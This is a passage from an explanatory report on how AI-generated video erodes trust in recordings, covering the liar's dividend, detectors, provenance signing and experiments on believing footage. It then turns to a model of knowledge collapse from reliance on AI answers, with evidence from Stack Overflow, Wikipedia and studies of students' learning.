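Audiences can judge a video by who published it instead of by whether it looks real. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues alerted readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to the problem of AI-generated images. The readers' trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterward, and after five months the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of its subscribers, equivalent to about a third fewer cancellations.

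Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a trustworthy source becomes more valuable as misinformation spreads. That reverses the lemons effect, since a newspaper that readers can tell apart from its rivals has more reason to pay for checking when fakes multiply. But the experiment covers only one established newspaper, and an unknown witness with a phone has no such reputation. AI can also imitate a trusted source. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) lists voices, documents and online personas among the proofs of identity that have become cheap to fake.

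Corroboration also helps. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes that Scots law requires a second independent source for the crucial facts in a criminal case. In the bribery example, if 10% of false accusations come with a fake video, one video justifies 36% confidence in the accusation, two independent videos justify 74%, and three justify 93%. In 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had captured it. Other reporters then found two videos from different angles. Rini observes that this settled the matter because nobody could have faked both overnight. Once AI can do that, a second angle adds little. If trust has already collapsed so far that a video carries no information, ten videos carry none either, and corroboration has to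 come from something else, such as phone records or a witness with a reputation to lose.

Software that detects fakes delays the loss of trust. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate the probability that a political recording is genuine if it has passed a detector, assuming 30% of such recordings in circulation are synthetic. The probability is 88% if the detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, and 96% if it catches 90% of fakes instead. They expect detectors to keep falling behind the newest generators, and to make mistakes on the compressed, badly lit clips that people shoot at rallies. Someone lying about a recording can cite such a mistake as expert support.

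*A Research Agenda* (2019) argues that, in theory, a forger's best strategy, given enough data and computing power, produces fakes that are statistically identical to real recordings. A detector can then only guess. Even before that point, a forger needs only one fake to get past the detector, and passing the test makes that fake more convincing than it would be if no detector existed.

Provenance systems take the opposite approach and certify real recordings. Under the main technical standard, C2PA, a camera attaches a record, called a manifest, to each file, listing the device, the time, any edits and who vouches for them. The camera computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if the recording is altered, the fingerprint no longer matches. A forger without an authorised key cannot produce a valid signature.

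Anyone can remove the manifest, however, which leaves an ordinary unsigned file. WhatsApp strips such data by default. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, some camera makers, editing tools and platforms had adopted the standard by 2026, but few recordings carried a manifest. Governments, meanwhile, have started to regulate fakes. Since February 2026 India has required platforms to label synthetic content and embed permanent markers in it, and since August the European Union has required people who deploy deepfake systems to disclose that they have done so. Neither rule is easy to enforce against producers abroad.

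If most genuine recordings carry a signature, those without one will look suspicious. In the calculation by Darapaneni and colleagues, if 90% of genuine recordings are signed, trust in an unsigned one that passes the better detector drops from 96% to 69%. They see this as the system working, because it pushes everyone to sign. This reinforcing feedback could tip society into a better state. But it would also cast doubt on honest witnesses with old phones, people who must stay anonymous, and anyone whose clip passed through an app that strips manifests. Rini notes that phone videos of police brutality have helped Black Americans confront a disbelieving public, and footage like that could easily be unsigned.

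### Whether photography has been through this before

Philosophers disagree about how much would be lost. Rini holds that watching a video is close to seeing the event oneself, whereas a painting or a verbal report requires trust in its maker. She expects a series of "backstop crises", public disputes over whether some damaging recording is real, and thinks each will make people more willing to doubt the next recording. In her view, video will eventually be just another form of testimony, only as credible as whoever made it, and will no longer discourage people from lying. Her argument implies a loop, though she does not model one. If people trust recordings less, they have less reason to tell the truth, and their lying makes them less reliable when they vouch for recordings.

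Don Fallis makes the more modest claim that deepfakes reduce the amount of information a video carries, as Habgood-Coote (2023) summarises it in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*. This fits the version of the bribery example without the feedback, where a video gradually goes from strong to weak evidence. Sorell (2022) challenges both Rini and Fallis in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, and doubts that deepfakes are well suited to believable political misinformation.

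Habgood-Coote argues that video never gave direct access to events. People who watch the news rely on a practice with rules about filming, editing and publishing, just as people who read a thermometer rely on those who designed and maintained it. The practice can survive a good deal of cheating if breaking the rules carries a penalty.

The history of photography supports this view. Photographers were combining negatives by the 1840s. In 1869, after a scandal over faked pictures of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph after that. In 1871 Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, in which he put the heads of real Communards on actors' bodies. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'", and film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of that year's Spanish-American War. A modern signing camera would have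 certified that footage, because its signature authenticates the file and not the scene.

Newspapers restored trust mainly by changing their own conduct. By the late 1890s, reporters had turned "fake" from a neutral name for a technique into an insult, and press photographers later used it against colleagues who doctored pictures. Faking became less common after the 1930s. This is good evidence that trust in a medium can survive widespread forgery, but rebuilding that trust took decades and relied on professionals who, unlike people who post anonymously, had jobs to lose.

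Rini adds that when people came to doubt photographs, they could still turn to video. "It's not clear to me that there's a ledge after this one," she told Axios (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019). Part of Habgood-Coote's case is also out of date. He cited the crude fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin from 2022 as signs that convincing ones were hard to make, but Darapaneni and colleagues report that by 2024 a consumer laptop was enough to make them.

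Written documents may be a better precedent, because people have always been able to forge them, yet we still use them as evidence by asking where they came from. When hackers leaked files from Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign with forgeries mixed in, the campaign and the press had time to expose the flaws, and the leak had little effect. Chesney and Citron also credit Macron's staff, who had planted false documents in their own system so that even genuine ones would be harder to believe if leaked.

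In *The actual epistemic crisis*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) doubts that technology is the root of the problem and calls AI's assault on reality an "opportunistic infection" in a society that was already weak. Nobody can personally check medicines, building codes and car brakes, so people rely on expert agencies, and Doctorow argues that industry captured those agencies long before deepfakes arrived. Fake calls from "your bank" succeed partly because real banks also call customers and demand personal details. Vladimir Putin's strategist Vladislav Surkov spread doubt without AI by announcing that he was secretly funding some of the groups that opposed Putin but not revealing which, so that any of them might be fake.

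Doctorow gives examples but does not measure how much trust the agencies lost or how much of today's doubt that loss explains. If he is right, society is less resilient than it once was, and a number of fakes it could have absorbed then may now be enough to tip it into distrusting real recordings. Better detectors and cameras that sign their recordings would not solve this on their own, because the public would still have to believe whoever tells them which signatures to trust.

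## What experiments and real cases show about trust in recordings

In most experiments on the liar's dividend, researchers show people evidence of a politician's real scandal, add a false claim from the politician that the evidence is fake, and ask people what they now think of the politician. The false claim works fairly consistently against written reports, but the results for video are mixed.

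### Politicians who call real evidence fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of one of four real incidents in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two experiments some watched it on video. In four experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or dismissed the story as misinformation. The politician stressed in one version of the dismissal that nobody can tell what is true any more, and blamed political opponents in another.

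After a written report, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how much answers vary between people, and political psychologists consider 0.2 a medium effect. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

After participants watched a video, three of the four tests showed no gain in support. The exception was blaming opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, so the dividend may grow as awareness spreads. But the later experiment also used a different survey panel and took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high.

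Part of the dividend may come from simply denying a scandal, which politicians did long before anyone could fake a video. In the remaining experiment, a claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but its lead over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find that falsely calling a real video a deepfake helped politicians more than apologizing. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring through a speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale, they rated the politician's leadership ability at 4.1 to 4.4 after the deepfake claim and about 3.0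 after the apology.

The gap is large, but much of it may reflect the damage done by apologizing, since an apology confirms the scandal. The researchers' own analysis supports this, because a stronger belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 points of the average 1.22-point gap. An experiment that compared the deepfake claim with silence would give a better estimate of the dividend.

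Grohmann and colleagues also point out that half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to dismiss. If so, the tactic should work best against a new clip of a little-known official. Both teams collected their data before OpenAI and Google released the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3 in 2025, so the tactic could work better against video now.

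Whether false claims could lead to a tipping point depends more on how they affect trust than on how much they help one politician. Schiff and colleagues expected each false claim to lower trust in the media, which would make the next one easier to believe. The claims did not lower trust compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim than after an apology, but Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Participants in the Grohmann study who thought the clip was fake trusted the media less, but they may have distrusted it already.

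### What a fake does to its viewers

In a 2020 study, the political communication researchers Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 British people a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some saw one of two short clips that didn't reveal the video was fake, and others saw the full video, which did. Asked whether Obama had ever used the insult, 16% said yes, 33% did not know and 51% said no. Among those who saw a short clip, 35% to 37% did not know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. People who were uncertain also reported less trust in news on social media.

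From this, Vaccari and Chadwick predicted a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust leads to cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share. That would be a reinforcing feedback, but the experiment tested only the early steps, and only once. The link between uncertainty and distrust is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the videos but could not assign the uncertainty. The estimated effect was also tiny, a loss of about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. Every participant saw some version of the deepfake, so the study cannot show how much trust people lose by seeing one rather than none.

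The damage to the person in the video is easier to measure. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. The fake videos did substantial harm to reputations, but the text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact checks reduced the harm. PsyPost describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which politicians' reputations fell even when viewers realised that the video was fake. A second viewing deepened the damage among American participants. But the fakes did not change opinions on the underlying issue. A fake video of Nancy Pelosi, for example, did not make Americans more supportive of the Capitol riot.

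These results support the idea that a fake can ruin a reputation without anyone believing it, but they aren't evidence of a threshold. If each fake harms one politician's reputation among the people who see it, the total harm grows with the number of fakes and viewers, and fact checks reduce it.

### What people can still tell apart

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026, *Sure Enough to Share?*) showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants identified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their average prediction beforehand was 62%, but they overrated themselves relative to other people by about 13 places out of 100.

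Earlier studies found that people tend to mistake AI-generated videos for real ones, whereas Xue and colleagues found almost no bias towards judging videos real or AI-generated. This could mean that people are becoming less trusting of video, but being asked to look for fakes puts them on their guard, and they may be less suspicious when scrolling through a feed. Overconfident participants were more likely to call clips human-made and more willing to share them.

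In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged whether each of about 17,900 clips of crises was real or generated. They were correct in 60.3% of judgements on generated clips, but they mistook real clips for generated ones in 22.8% of judgements on real clips.

Mistaking genuine clips for fakes does the most harm while fakes are still rare. If 100 of every 1,000 crisis clips were fake (an invented number) and viewers judged them as these reviewers did, they would reject about 60 fakes and 205 genuine clips, so 77% of the clips they rejected would be real. Viewers may raise fewer false alarms in practice, because nine in ten clips in the test were generated, and reviewers who noticed this had reason to be suspicious.

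Experts are struggling too. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, has spent years authenticating recordings for courts, governments and journalists. He told GBH that ordinary people were roughly at chance with images, about 65% accurate with voices and a little better with video, with all three heading towards chance. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (June 2026) summarised a New York Times profile in which Farid had begun to fail his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (July 2026) reported that deepfakes were evading tools he had created.

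Farid is still confident that he can reach the right answer given enough time. But an average social media post gets half its views within about 90 seconds, and he estimates that after 20 minutes an answer comes too late. In court, where he may have months, he looks for specific traces that generators leave behind and shows the jury where he found them, so that jurors don't have to trust his eyes or a computer's output, he explained in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. Recordings could therefore remain good evidence in court long after people stop believing clips on their phones.

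Farid also worries about software that flags real people as fake. He says that if it does this often, users will ignore it as they would a car alarm. Lyu (2026) agrees that human inspection has little future, writing in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate".

### Warnings, labels and their side effects

Warnings about fakes could themselves cause some of the harm by making people doubt genuine material. In the German newspaper experiment by Campante and colleagues, the warning raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the fall in trust.

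Warnings about fake images can also make people distrust authentic ones, but this depends on the warning. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short tips about specific visual flaws helped people spot fake images without making them more suspicious of authentic ones. Similar tips had increased scepticism in earlier work. The paper suggests that this was partly because earlier participants judged images paired with news headlines, so their prior beliefs about the story affected their judgments. People usually see pictures in the news with headlines too. Tips about visible flaws also become less useful as image generators stop making those mistakes.

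*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews several experiments in which readers trusted news less when it was labelled as AI-generated, even if it was accurate. One explanation is that readers assume no human checked the work. These experiments mostly concern text, but a campaign or publisher that expects the same reaction to video has a reason to leave the label off.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that many campaigns did not disclose their use of AI in ads. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it. Some of these ads only used AI in place of stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that never took place. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns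 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that spending on such ads was more than 3,000 times as high as in 2024, partly because campaigns had spent at most about $62,000 that year. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. These figures don't measure how many voters the ads misled or how many came to doubt genuine footage as a result.

On social media, marks that identify AI video often don't reach viewers. A New York Times report, which appears in the forum thread *The Concept of Post Fact Society*, describes companies that offer to remove watermarks and notes that editing or sharing a video can remove the data identifying it as AI-made. The newspaper also analysed more than 3,000 comments on an AI-generated TikTok video about food stamps and found that nearly two-thirds of the commenters responded as if it were real. Commenters are not a random sample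 of viewers, and sceptics may have scrolled on without commenting. Some users of Sora, OpenAI's video app, also wanted clearer marks. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes one who asked why the videos didn't "say sora on them".

Provenance records for genuine footage get lost in the same way. As long as most synthetic videos carry no label, a missing label is little evidence that a video is real.

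The fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in the United Kingdom between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* classes 94 of them as substantively misleading and 46 as having real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The items drew tens of millions of views, but Full Fact describes them as a snapshot, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such content is or how fast it is growing. Full Fact argues that the misleading items gave the public more reasons to distrust information. This is plausible, but classifying content does not measure whether anyone's trust fell.

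### Courts, wars and elections

People accused of wrongdoing were calling recordings fake before AI could make good ones. Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", even though experts had confirmed they were real. Voters re-elected him in 2019, but he may have won for other reasons, so the case doesn't show whether the denial helped him.

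The tactic has a weaker record in court, at least in the best-known American case. Prosecutors charged Guy Reffitt with bringing a handgun to the Capitol riot of January 2021. The encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend* says his lawyer suggested the evidence might be AI-generated. The jury convicted him in 2022. But *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* points out that a commander at the International Criminal Court can gain from calling a recorded order a voice clone even if he doesn't persuade the judges.

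In a war, leaders can deny responsibility for an attack without disputing the footage of it. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, President Trump first suggested that Iran or another country might have fired it, because the United States sells Tomahawks abroad. Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American. Trump's suggestion did not depend on the video being fake, because even a perfectly authenticated recording of a missile may not show who launched it.

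Sometimes people are doubted when they are trying to prove something true. In March 2026, according to a New York Times headline cited in the same encyclopedia entry, the Israeli leader Benjamin Netanyahu posted a "proof of life" video while AI was making people doubt what was real. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup in 2019. Schiff and colleagues, who discuss the Gabon case, warn that politicians who rebut actual deepfakes may not get a "truth-teller's dividend" either.

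Whether people believe a recording often depends on whose side it helps. In March 2024, during Sudan's civil war, the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared audio in which the army chief, General al-Burhan, supposedly ordered attacks on civilians. Investigators at Beam Mersad found it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyses the public's replies. Most commenters distrusted the recording, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Commenters otherwise judged it mainly by its source and by whether it fitted their politics. Some accepted the recording as real and argued about its context. If this is typical of societies at war, recordings there had already lost much of their power to settle disputes, and more fakes may do less damage than they would in a more trusting country.

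Known cases are a poor guide to how often liars succeed in dismissing genuine recordings as fake. Reporters write about denials that attract attention, usually because someone has shown them to be false. If an editor drops a genuine video because nobody can verify it in time, the liar has succeeded completely, and the public never hears of it.

### Looking for a tipping point in trust

The available surveys do not show the pattern expected if fakes had already pushed trust past a threshold. Trust should then fall faster as fakes spread and keep falling after the initial shock. In Gallup's annual poll, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell six points in two years, from 40% in 2020 to 34% in 2022, before AI video was widely available. It fell another six points over the next three years, to 28% in 2025. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*,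 which covers dozens of countries, average trust in news fell from 44% in 2021 to 40% in 2023 and was still 40% in 2025.

The steady figures are only mildly reassuring. Both series end before the 2026 surge in synthetic political advertising, and the pasture model shows that a system can decline gradually until shortly before it collapses. Both series also measure trust in news organisations, not in recordings, and one can change without the other. No comparable long series appears to exist for trust in visual evidence.

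Small surveys are no substitute, because their results vary too much. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, 28% of participants who saw no claim of misinformation said they trusted the media in February 2021. A few months later, the figure was 33% in another sample from the same survey company. A difference that large between two samples would hide several years of gradual decline.

Experiments cannot detect a change that affects everyone at once. They compare people who saw a fake, a warning or a false denial with people who did not, but both groups live in the same society. If years of disbelief led newsrooms to verify less footage, both groups would see less footage that has been verified, and comparing them would not reveal the change. A larger sample would not help. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* is the registration of a trial that a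 German news outlet completed in October 2025 with about 150,000 subscribers. A trial of that size can detect very small effects on individual readers, but it has the same limitation.

The feedback that could create a threshold also depends on how witnesses and newsrooms behave, which these experiments do not study. Researchers could look for this feedback by following several countries over some years and recording how many fakes circulate, how much people believe genuine footage, and how much newsrooms spend on verification. If belief in genuine footage fell one year, spending on verification fell the next, and belief then fell further, that would be evidence of a feedback loop, though not yet of a threshold.

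## How reliance on AI answers could shrink shared human knowledge

Shared knowledge depends on work that mostly benefits other people. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to get her own system running again. If she also explains the bug on a public forum, thousands of strangers can use the explanation, but she gains little herself. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she never works out an explanation to post.

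Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this problem mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, under some conditions, a small improvement in AI is enough to make a society eventually lose all its general knowledge, which they call knowledge collapse. Their analysis is purely theoretical.

### Why better AI reduces learning

In the model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how diseases work, which all doctors share, and context-specific knowledge of her patient. Knowing the patient's symptoms is useless without understanding diseases. Her effort to learn produces both kinds at once. But one doctor adds so little to medicine as a whole that she studies only to help her own patients, and AI can now tell her what she wants to know about them.

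General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and treatments appear. Its stock, X, changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ·I·e) + Σ²

X is the precision of what the community knows, or one divided by the variance of its error. Each person puts effort e into learning, I people pool what they learn, and each unit of effort adds λ units of general knowledge. Σ² is how much the facts change each period.

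Suppose, using invented numbers, that X is 4, Σ² is 0.1 and people's learning adds 2.67 each period. Learning raises X to 6.67, and the change in the facts then brings it back to 4, since 1/6.67 + 0.1 = 0.25 = 1/4. If everyone stops learning, X falls to 2.9 after one period and 2.2 after two.

Better AI lowers e because precision has diminishing returns. The model counts a judgement as right if it falls within a fixed margin of the truth. With a precision of 1, someone judges their own case correctly 68% of the time, and enough study to add another unit of precision raises this to 84%. If AI has already brought the precision to 4, they are right 95% of the time, and the same study adds only 2 percentage points, so most people will study less.

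The reward for studying also depends on X, because knowing the details of a case is more useful to people who understand the general facts. When people learn less, general knowledge declines, which gives the next cohort less reason to learn.

### How the healthy state disappears

Whether this feedback creates a tipping point depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The model measures the burden of effort e as e^α/α, so a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 1/(α − 1) per cent. The cut is 2% at α = 1.5 and 5% at α = 1.2. Knowledge can become trapped at zero only if the cut is larger than 4%, which means α below 1.25.

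The table below is an illustrative calculation from the model's equations with α = 1.2 and Σ² = 0.1. It assumes that X would settle at 4 without AI and that each person's study adds only slightly to the precision of their knowledge about their own case.

| AI accuracy (added precision) | Own case judged correctly | Healthy level of X | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 4.0 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 3.1 | 0.02 |
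| 0.2 | 73% | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 76% | none | none |

As in the pasture, moderate pressure leaves two stable states, here a healthy level of knowledge and zero, with a dividing line between them. As AI becomes more accurate, the healthy level falls and the dividing line rises until they meet, in this model at an accuracy of about 0.34. Above that accuracy, knowledge can only collapse to zero.

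This example also shows how strong the assumption about effort is. In it, AI raises the share of correct judgements from 68% to about 75%. Even before general knowledge declines, this cuts the reward for study by 27%, and people respond by cutting their effort by 80%. That drop in effort destroys all general knowledge.

Crossing the threshold abruptly changes where society ends up, but society gets there slowly. Even if nobody learned anything, X would take about 23 periods to fall from 4 to 0.4, and more than 1,000 to fall below 0.009. Until X falls below 0.009, removing AI completely would let knowledge recover. Only reducing AI accuracy might not be enough. Once X has dropped to 0.1, reducing accuracy from 0.4 to 0.3 leaves X below the dividing line, while reducing it to 0.2 puts X above.

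The condition α < 1.25 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain knowledge with the effort people choose when very little knowledge, X, is left. For small X, changes in the facts destroy about Σ²X² of it per period, so maintaining it takes effort of order X². The reward for studying shrinks with the square root of X, so people choose effort of order X^(1/(2(α−1))). At X = 0.01, ignoring constants, the needed effort is 0.0001. If α is 1.2, people choose 0.00001, a tenth of what is needed, and knowledge dies out. If α is 1.5, they choose 0.01, a hundred times what is needed, and it recovers. The constants affect how small X must be before this comparison determines the outcome, but they don't change the outcome as X approaches zero.

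If α is above 1.25, better AI still lowers the healthy level of knowledge, but there is no trap, and knowledge recovers if AI becomes less accurate. Whether a trap exists therefore depends on how strongly people respond, and Kallel and El Louadi object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) that Acemoglu and his co-authors never measure this. They also expect the response to differ between fields, because liability, licensing and reputation keep doctors and engineers learning even when AI gives good answers. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents another model in which the healthy state disappears once AI assistance passes a critical level, but this model is also theoretical and doesn't show that people respond strongly enough for that to happen.

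### What could prevent the collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues discuss several ways to protect general knowledge. Mandatory training, such as the minimum years of medical school, makes effort less responsive to AI. Better pooling of what people learn raises the collapse threshold, though they prove that in very large communities the threshold rises only with the logarithm of the community's size. In the example above, ten times as many people sharing their findings would raise the threshold from 0.34 to about 0.9. AI can also improve pooling, but very accurate AI still drives general knowledge towards zero unless this effect grows quickly enough with accuracy.

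Their most controversial remedy is to limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise. If knowledge had already fallen too far, a regulator would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then allow it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy. The best cap is below the collapse threshold, at about 83% of it if α is 1.2 and the community is very large. A regulator would need to know the threshold to set the cap, but nobody knows where it is. Kallel and El Louadi add that no company has a reason to make its product worse, and that a country leading in AI has little interest in an international limit. They consider better pooling more promising, and in the model it always makes people better off.

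Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out people who spend their time passing on knowledge. She compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies help to raise children long after having their own. A senior surgeon doesn't train juniors to get help with her own next case, so AI doesn't remove her motive for teaching. Robbins argues that even a few such people would add a steady flow of knowledge, so shared knowledge could no longer settle at zero.

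She is right that the stock of knowledge need not fall to zero, and as she points out, the original paper already contains the proof. Acemoglu and his co-authors model "synthetic data", knowledge that AI generates without human effort, as a constant addition to the stock. This keeps the lowest possible state above zero, and a constant contribution from experts would have the same mathematical effect. But they also prove that more accurate AI lowers this state, and they don't establish whether a threshold remains between low and high knowledge.

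In the example from the table, the objection is stronger than Robbins claims. If committed experts supply 1% of the knowledge that learning added before AI, the tipping point disappears, and the decline becomes steep but reversible. It is still severe, because at an AI accuracy of 0.4, knowledge settles at about 0.9 instead of 4. If the experts supply 10%, it settles at about 2. However, this assumes that the experts' contribution is permanent. If AI discourages novices from learning, there may be fewer experts to replace those who retire.

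AI's own discoveries are an even bigger challenge to the assumption that only people add to general knowledge. AI systems now prove major theorems, and a correct proof adds to general knowledge whoever finds it. Kallel and El Louadi had already called this assumption the model's most vulnerable, citing AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. They extend the model's law of motion with a term for what AI contributes. If that term grows fast enough as AI improves, better AI increases the stock of general knowledge even while people learn less.

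Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create new knowledge where a computer can check the result, as in formal proofs and games, so the model gives little reason to expect shared knowledge to collapse in mathematics. They think their basic model fits fields where checking is slow or expensive. It can take years to find out whether a treatment works or a teaching method helps, and AI that proposes ideas faster doesn't remove the wait.

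The model also assumes that everyone can use public knowledge without effort. A proof that nobody understands adds to the public record but may not help anyone make a decision. AI could therefore keep expanding the record while fewer people can use it. The model cannot represent this because X stands for both what the community has on record and what its members know.

### What happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

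The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has fallen almost to zero since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users posted 1,336,266 questions in 2022, 788,512 in 2023, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, which was 99.3% fewer than in the peak month, March 2014. These counts leave out deleted posts, so the true fall is probably larger.

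AI did not cause all of this. Questions had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and many newcomers found the moderators hostile. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* also points to a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the site's rules on AI content. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing the site with platforms where they expected a smaller effect. They estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on the site by 25% within six months.

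*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages from November 2020 to November 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% below the earlier trend. It fell most for the most popular languages, where AI had the most text to learn from. In a sample of questions about Python, the share of basic questions fell from 33% to about 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

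The number of advanced Python questions may have fallen even though their share rose, which would weaken Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. If Python questions fell as much as questions across the whole site did between 2022 and 2025, the number of advanced ones fell by about 70%.

People still ask one another for help in some online communities. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 advice communities on the discussion site Reddit, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts had not increased enough to hide even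 the smallest decline reported in earlier studies of Reddit.

They then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found differences as large as those in the published studies. For example, posts in communities for casual questions fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling at about that rate. This casts doubt on studies without a suitable comparison group, including some on Stack Overflow. But differences of this size can hardly explain that site's fall of more than 90% in three years. The main Reddit comparison also covers only the first six months after the release, when far fewer people used AI.

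Wikipedia has lost readers more readily than editors. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) studied the summaries that Google began placing above its US search results in May 2024. They compared about half a million English articles with the German and French versions, whose readers mostly didn't have the summaries yet. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5%, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The Pew Research Center notes that in October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported about 8% fewer human page views than a year earlier.

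The Wikimedia Foundation fears a feedback loop. It warned, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. The encyclopedia could then get worse and lose more readers.

So far there is evidence that Wikipedia is losing readers, but little that it is losing editors. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote, found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views compared with other articles. The effect on edits was "suggestive, though inconclusive". *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 25 years of edits to the English edition, up to July 2025, and found short-term changes after ChatGPT's release but little evidence that AI had altered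 the long-term trends. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) also describes the effects on editing as muted. Editors may react more slowly than readers because those who have maintained articles for years have more reason to stay.

### What people learn when AI helps them

Consistent with the model, experiments suggest that good answers can reduce learning, but the effect depends on how people use the AI. In a study of about 1,000 high-school students by Bastani and colleagues (2025), students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on math practice problems, then 17% worse on an exam without it. A version that guided students instead of simply answering removed most of the harm.

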